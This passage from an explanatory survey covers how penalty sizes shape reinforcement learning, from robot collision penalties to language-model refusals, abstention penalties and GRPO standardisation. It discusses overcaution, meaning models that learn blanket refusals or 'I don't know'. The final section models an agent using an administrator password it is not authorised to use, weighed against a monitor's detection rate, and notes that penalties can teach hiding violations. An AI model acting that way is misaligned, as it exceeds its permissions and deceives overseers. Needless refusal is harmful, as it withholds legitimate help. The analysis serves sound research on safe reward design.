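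Advice about which rewards train well is also hard to generalise. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for principles by computing reward functions that make the best action stand out from the alternatives. One of their conclusions is that penalising each step leads to faster learning than rewarding the goal. They tested this mainly with Q-learning, and Booth and colleagues object that fast learning may depend on the pairing of a reward function with an algorithm. Penalising each step can also conflict with safety, since it makes any hazard that ends the episode more attractive. The size of safety penalty that an agent can learn from changes as the agent improves, so a single recommended value would suit only part of training.

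Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators may disagree, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the interests of the people it affects. A designer who stops tuning when the agent's behaviour looks acceptable makes this decision without recording it.

Watching an agent is a poor way to choose the size of a penalty. If an agent crashes in 1% of episodes, a designer who watches 100 episodes has a 37% chance of seeing no crash. If it crashes in 0.01% of episodes, the chance is 99%. Two penalties that lead to these crash rates can therefore look equally good to the designer, even though one agent crashes 100 times as often as the other.

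### When tuning is legitimate

Knox and colleagues object to trial and error because it changes the problem to suit the solution, but they accept it in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward, because shaping is part of the training method and doesn't change the definition of success. A designer may also revise the true reward after learning something about the task. For example, someone who watches a delivery robot brush past pedestrians may realise that near misses frighten people and add a penalty for near misses.

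Lowering a collision penalty because the robot refuses to move makes sense only if the designer treats the lower value as a temporary training aid. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two reward functions, one that describes the task and one used for training. The designer can then adjust the training reward freely and judge every agent by the task reward. For a safety penalty, this means fixing the task's accident penalty before training and using it to calculate the reported returns, even if the agent learned from a smaller one.

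The distinction depends on the designer's honesty. After a week with a robot that won't move, a designer can easily conclude that collisions matter less than they had thought. Designers can check a new penalty by asking whether they could justify it to someone who had never seen the agent train.

### Fitting weights to preferences

Designers can get feedback on a reward function without training an agent. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* compares how a reward function and a human expert rank pairs of trajectories. Leaving ties aside, it is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. If they agree on 12 of 15 pairs and disagree on 3, it is 0.6. In a study of 11 practitioners, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) found that seeing this score made participants 41% more successful at picking good reward functions for the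 Hungry Thirsty task.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. All of them could see the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final weights from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it.

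The groups were very small. The group without the score had five people, and its average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20. This is possible only if one person's agents nearly always landed on the pad and the other four people's almost never did. The score also didn't save much work. Participants with it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it.

A perfect alignment score is also weak evidence that a penalty is the right size. Knox's reward function with −50 for a crash scores 1 because it ranks driving, parking and crashing correctly, but it would also score 1 with −100,000. To tell these values apart, the expert has to compare trade-offs, such as whether many successful trips and one crash are better than no trips at all.

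*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a systematic way to ask such questions. The method generates pairs of hypothetical trajectories, and the designer says which one in each pair is better. Suppose a reward function has one term for deliveries and one for broken vases. If the designer would accept one broken vase for 100 extra deliveries, the penalty for a vase must be smaller than the reward for 100 deliveries, and the next question can use 50 instead. With more terms, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

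This method turns the value judgement into a series of explicit answers that other people can dispute, but it relies on those answers being right, because one mistake can rule out the correct weights. The resulting penalty reflects how bad the harm is judged to be, and an agent may still be unable to learn from a penalty of that size.

### Language models as reward designers

Since language models can write code, researchers have had them write reward functions. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model design rewards for winning races in a realistic racing game while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, including the weights. The system trained agents on five of them, and a model that can interpret video picked the best agent. A person then described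 what that agent did well or badly, and the language model revised the rewards.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times. They called a final agent valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five agents trained on expert-designed rewards.

| Procedure | Valid agents | Agents that placed better than the expert-designed one |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
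| One agent per round, human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, no human feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the person reduced performance more than removing most of the search did. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to agents that exceeded the safety limits on collisions and time off the track. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, and much stronger models have since appeared, so a language model working alone might do better today.

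The language model had little trouble choosing what to reward but more trouble setting the weights. In the runs with human feedback, all 200 reward functions had separate terms for collisions and leaving the track. When Ma and colleagues kept the terms and refitted only the weights, almost every reward function could closely match the best one. They then retrained agents with the adjusted versions of two poor reward functions. One improved, while the other produced agents that finished higher but collided more. They describe setting the weights as an open problem.

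The procedure resembles what the survey's respondents did by hand, but with more agents per round. One run trains 20 agents for 300 epochs each, which is four times the training of a full racing agent. A full agent takes about ten days to train on a graphics processor and a dozen game consoles. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that earlier systems often need either human feedback or extensive search, and proposes splitting a task into short stages with simpler rewards. This may make each stage easier to learn, but someone still has to decide how much a collision in one stage should count against finishing the whole task.

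Automation is most useful when tuning has to be repeated. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) addresses games, where weights tuned for one version may stop being optimal when developers change the rules. It uses a language model to propose new weights based on a description of the desired behaviour and statistics from earlier training rounds. The process still involves trial and error, but designers don't have to repeat it by hand after every update.

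A system can also hide the value judgement in its instructions. *VORTEX* (2025) keeps the original task reward and has a language model write an additional reward for human preferences and revise it after comparing the results, so the user doesn't have to specify trade-off weights. In one example, the prompt asks for "slightly higher coverage" of a demographic group with "minimal reward loss". The language model has to turn those words into a trade-off, and a user who disagrees with it has to look at the outcome, reword the request and try again.

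## Penalties in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning is also a common late stage in training language models. An episode is usually one answer to one prompt, and the reward comes when the answer is complete. A violation can be a harmful answer, a false statement or, when the model operates software, an unauthorised action. A needless refusal or "I don't know" is the counterpart of standing still. These responses are available for every prompt and rarely break a rule, so a model facing too large a penalty can fall back on them.

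### Fixed weights against a multiplier

In the usual form of training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. The cost is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one.

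The simplest way to combine reward and cost is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 made the model more harmless but less helpful, while weights of 0.01 and 0.5 made it more helpful but less harmless. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but a Lagrange multiplier that adapted during training did better still in evaluations using GPT-4.

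The negative costs may explain part of this result. Suppose a useful, harmless answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of −1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. At a weight of ν, the answer scores 4 + ν and the refusal scores 5ν, so the refusal scores higher at any weight above 1, although both are harmless. With a fixed weight, the model still gains from extra harmlessness after it is safe enough. An adaptive multiplier shrinks once the average cost is under the budget, which reduces that gain.

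The budget still applies to an average, so individual answers can exceed it. Dai and colleagues set it at 0 in the first of three training rounds and at −3 in the other two. They had started with a limit on every answer, but replaced it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer will meet it.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Each round also brought new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier. The comparison with fixed weights tests that effect more directly.

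Later methods keep the separate cost but differ in how they weight or limit it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that also take images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed weight but applies the penalty only when the average cost of a batch exceeds a threshold. This also removes the bonus for unnecessary harmlessness in the example above. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises other successors, which replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

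Changing the mix of training prompts can have an effect similar to changing the penalty weight. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), an OpenAI study, a larger share of safety-related prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often. Two laboratories using the same penalty could therefore produce models that differ in how cautious they are if their prompt mixes differ.

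### Grading violations by severity

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that replaced this for GPT-5. The reward is the product of two scores, each given by a separate reward model. The first measures the answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1. The second measures its safety, from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between.

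The scores below are invented, for four possible answers to a question about a dangerous chemical.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Rewards are never negative, so the only deterrent to a violation is losing the reward for a good safe answer. Suppose a full answer to an ambiguous question has a probability q of scoring 0 for safety, which makes its reward 0, and otherwise earns a reward of 1. Its average reward is 1 − q, which beats a safe explanation that scores 0.6 whenever q is below 40%. If the only safe option were a bare refusal that scores 0.1, the full answer would be better whenever q is below 90%. Yuan and colleagues make such risky answers less attractive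 by counting indirect help as helpfulness, so a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives can also score well.

If the reward for a severe violation were −9, the full answer would be worth giving only if the risk of such a violation were below 4%. The model would be more careful with dangerous questions, but it would also withhold more from people with legitimate ones. The paper doesn't compare penalties of different sizes, so its results can't show whether zero is the right reward for a severe violation.

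To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two models were similarly safe overall on benign and clearly malicious prompts, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

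The automatic helpfulness scores rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice can score 2, so changing the style of refusals is enough to raise the average. The new method also changed the example answers that the model learned from before reinforcement learning, so the reward formula isn't responsible for the whole gain.

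The remaining violations were also less serious. On biology prompts that could lead to serious harm, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model with refusal training. One would expect this from a reward that distinguishes small violations from large ones, though GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

### Penalties as confidence targets

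For factual questions, the size of a penalty has an exact interpretation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses P. If the model has a probability c of being right, answering returns

c − (1 − c) × P

on average. This is positive when c > P/(1 + P). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = P/(1 + P) and solve for P:

P = t/(1 − t)

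This is the break-even formula with "I don't know" as the safe option. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating t and the penalty in the instructions of each test question.

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |

The September 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of about 0.67.

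When wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong, and they argue that this rewards models for bluffing. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm of a mistake, but that this depends on the question, the application and the users. Stating the target openly at least makes the test fair, even if the target is arbitrary.

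A designer can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and tunes the abstention reward a. Answering then has the higher expected reward when confidence exceeds (1 + a)/2, so an abstention reward of 0.5 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining.

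*TIAR* (2026) points out that the common rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 50%. It proposes an abstention reward that falls from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on questions it always gets right, passing through 0 at a success rate of 50%. But the threshold stays at 50%, because answering and abstaining still have the same expected reward there. The scheme only changes how strongly the model is pushed to answer above that point and abstain below it, so a designer who wants 90% confidence still has to change the penalty.

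### Training with wrong-answer penalties

Telling a model about the penalty may not be enough to make it abstain instead of answering wrongly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school maths, medical and science questions. The prompts stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong. Newer models may respond better to such instructions.

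Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with each penalty in a separate run. The training used puzzles in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth.

| Penalty | Confidence needed | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 15% wrong answers, almost never abstains |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50%, 67% or 83% | under 2% wrong answers, abstains mostly on hard puzzles |
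| 10 | 91% | under 1% wrong answers, abstains on most hard puzzles |
| 20 | 95% | always abstains |

At a penalty of 20, a model can score higher than it would by always abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 10 and scored it using a penalty of 20. It averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains gets 0. The model trained with a penalty of 20 had therefore failed to learn a better policy that the same network could represent. The SafeLife and torque experiments did not include this comparison.

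The run at a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. Around step 80, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. A researcher who stopped at step 80 would have concluded that 10 was too large. At a penalty of 20, the format rules may have further encouraged the model to abstain, because an answer that was badly formatted or too long incurred half the penalty. Long reasoning therefore risked losing 10 points, while a quick "I don't know" avoided that risk.

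A different model's behaviour changed more gradually on harder competition maths. At a penalty of 1, it still got 87.6% of answers right and 6.25% wrong. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but increased abstentions from almost none to 34%. The model lost about three correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided, which is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a correct one.

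In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) chose penalties relative to a model's starting ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B was initially right on 70.1% of the school maths problems it attempted, so answering every problem would break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at each of four penalties around this value.

| Penalty relative to 2.34 | Penalty | Abstentions after training |
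|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 0.59 | 1–3% |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 6% |
| 4 times | 9.38 | 99% or more |

At a penalty of 2.93, answering every problem is worthwhile once accuracy passes 75%. The model reached that accuracy within 40 steps, soon enough that it kept answering. At a penalty of 9.38, it needed about 90% accuracy but reached only 77–80% before it stopped answering. It then abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, so it had learned to avoid answering in general instead of recognising which answers were risky.

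Once every sampled response to a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so training no longer favours any response over another. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of such collapses and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

One remedy is to start with a small penalty and raise it later. Knox and colleagues suggested this for driving but didn't test it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested an equivalent schedule on a logic task. The model could make an unproved claim for a guaranteed reward, or give an honest answer that was rewarded only if a program accepted the supporting evidence. Raising the guaranteed reward makes attempting an honest answer less attractive, just as raising the penalty for a wrong answer does.

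Three runs with a high guaranteed reward from the start ended with honest answers on 20–47% of the problems where the claim was false. Three others, which began from a model first trained without any guaranteed reward, ended at 78–82%. A model can therefore do well with a guaranteed reward added later, even if that reward would have hindered it at the start. The second group had 200 extra steps of training, so the comparison doesn't show that adding the reward later saves compute.

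A company might prefer one model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could be best at every stated confidence target. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on competition maths with penalties from 0 to 10 in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better, which suggests that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method also failed to make models behave differently at different targets, and proposes a new method to fix this.

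### How group standardisation changes a penalty

Many language models train with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates an *advantage* for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across prompts, but it can also remove the effect of a penalty's size.

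If a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the penalty cancels out. Take three correct answers worth 1 point each and one wrong answer worth −P. The group average is (3 − P)/4, and the standard deviation is 0.433 × (1 + P). Each correct answer is (1 + P)/4 above the average, and dividing this by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.58. The wrong answer's advantage is −1.73. Both advantages are the same whether P is 1 or 1,000.

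The penalty matters only when a group contains at least three different rewards. With one correct answer, one "I don't know" and one wrong answer, the advantages are as follows.

| Penalty P | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.60 | −1.41 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.70 | −1.41 |

The advantage of the wrong answer can't fall much below −1.41, however large the penalty. A larger penalty instead brings the advantage of "I don't know" closer to that of a correct answer. At a penalty of 10 the gap is only 0.20, and at 100 it has almost disappeared, so in such groups training does little to favor a correct answer over an abstention.

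In other groups, standardisation has the opposite effect and makes the model answer too readily. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, standardisation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. If one response is an answer and the other an abstention, the answer gets an advantage of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. On average, training then favours answering whenever confidence is above 50%, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9 so that the model would answer only above 90%. The threshold is also 50% in a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, where the answer's advantage is 2.65 or −2.65.

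The effective confidence threshold therefore depends on which responses are in the group, and t/(1 − t) no longer gives the right penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov also find that standardisation moves the threshold, by an amount that depends on the group size and on how success rates vary between questions. They left out the division in their own experiments. Mohamadi and colleagues trained on the puzzles with Dr. GRPO, a variant that also omits it. Someone who copies their penalties into standard GRPO may get quite different behaviour.

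Standardisation can also give a tiny penalty the same effect as a huge one. If four responses all fail the task and one also receives a penalty of 0.01 for untidy formatting, that response's advantage is −1.73, the same as it would be with a penalty of 100 for a dangerous answer. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this kind of amplification with a small additional reward for agents. Varying the size of that reward over a tenfold range made no clear difference, and training collapsed at every setting.

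Subtracting the group average doesn't cause these problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division by the standard deviation as the step that changes the training objective. Without the division, rewards keep their relative sizes, but the noise from rare, large losses also stays large. The wrong answer in the last row of the table would then have an advantage of −67.

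Removing the division can also make a second goal harder to learn. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, but without the division it never did. The paper's method, which standardises each reward separately, reached 81% and was also more accurate. For a safety penalty, this approach would prevent the task reward from drowning out the penalty, but the designer would still have to choose a weight for each standardised reward.

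### Actions outside an agent's authority

A language model that operates software can break a rule by using access without permission. Suppose an agent repairs servers and earns 1 point for each completed repair. It completes 60% of jobs within its permissions and 95% if it uses an administrator password that it has found but is not authorized to use. It earns nothing for handing a job to a person.

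If a monitoring program detects a share d of the unauthorised uses and subtracts P each time, using the password earns the agent 0.95 − dP on average. The agent does better to respect its permissions once P exceeds 0.35/d, which is 0.7 if the monitor detects half the violations and 3.5 if it detects a tenth. If there were no false alarms, a designer could make up for a weak monitor with a larger penalty.

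False alarms limit how large the penalty can usefully be. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of authorised repairs, working within the rules returns 0.6 − 0.05P, and the agent does best to hand over every job once P exceeds 12. The minimum penalty also rises, to 0.35/(d − 0.05), because false alarms lower the return of an agent that obeys the rules.

| Violations detected | Penalties at which the agent works within its authority |
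|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 to 12 |
| 20% | 2.3 to 12 |
| 10% | 7 to 12 |
| below about 8% | none |

The same calculation applies to a classifier that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, with refusing in place of handing over the job. A monitor that detects more violations or raises fewer false alarms widens the usable range, but raising the penalty doesn't. Penalising what a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide its violations, which lowers the detection rate and narrows the range again.
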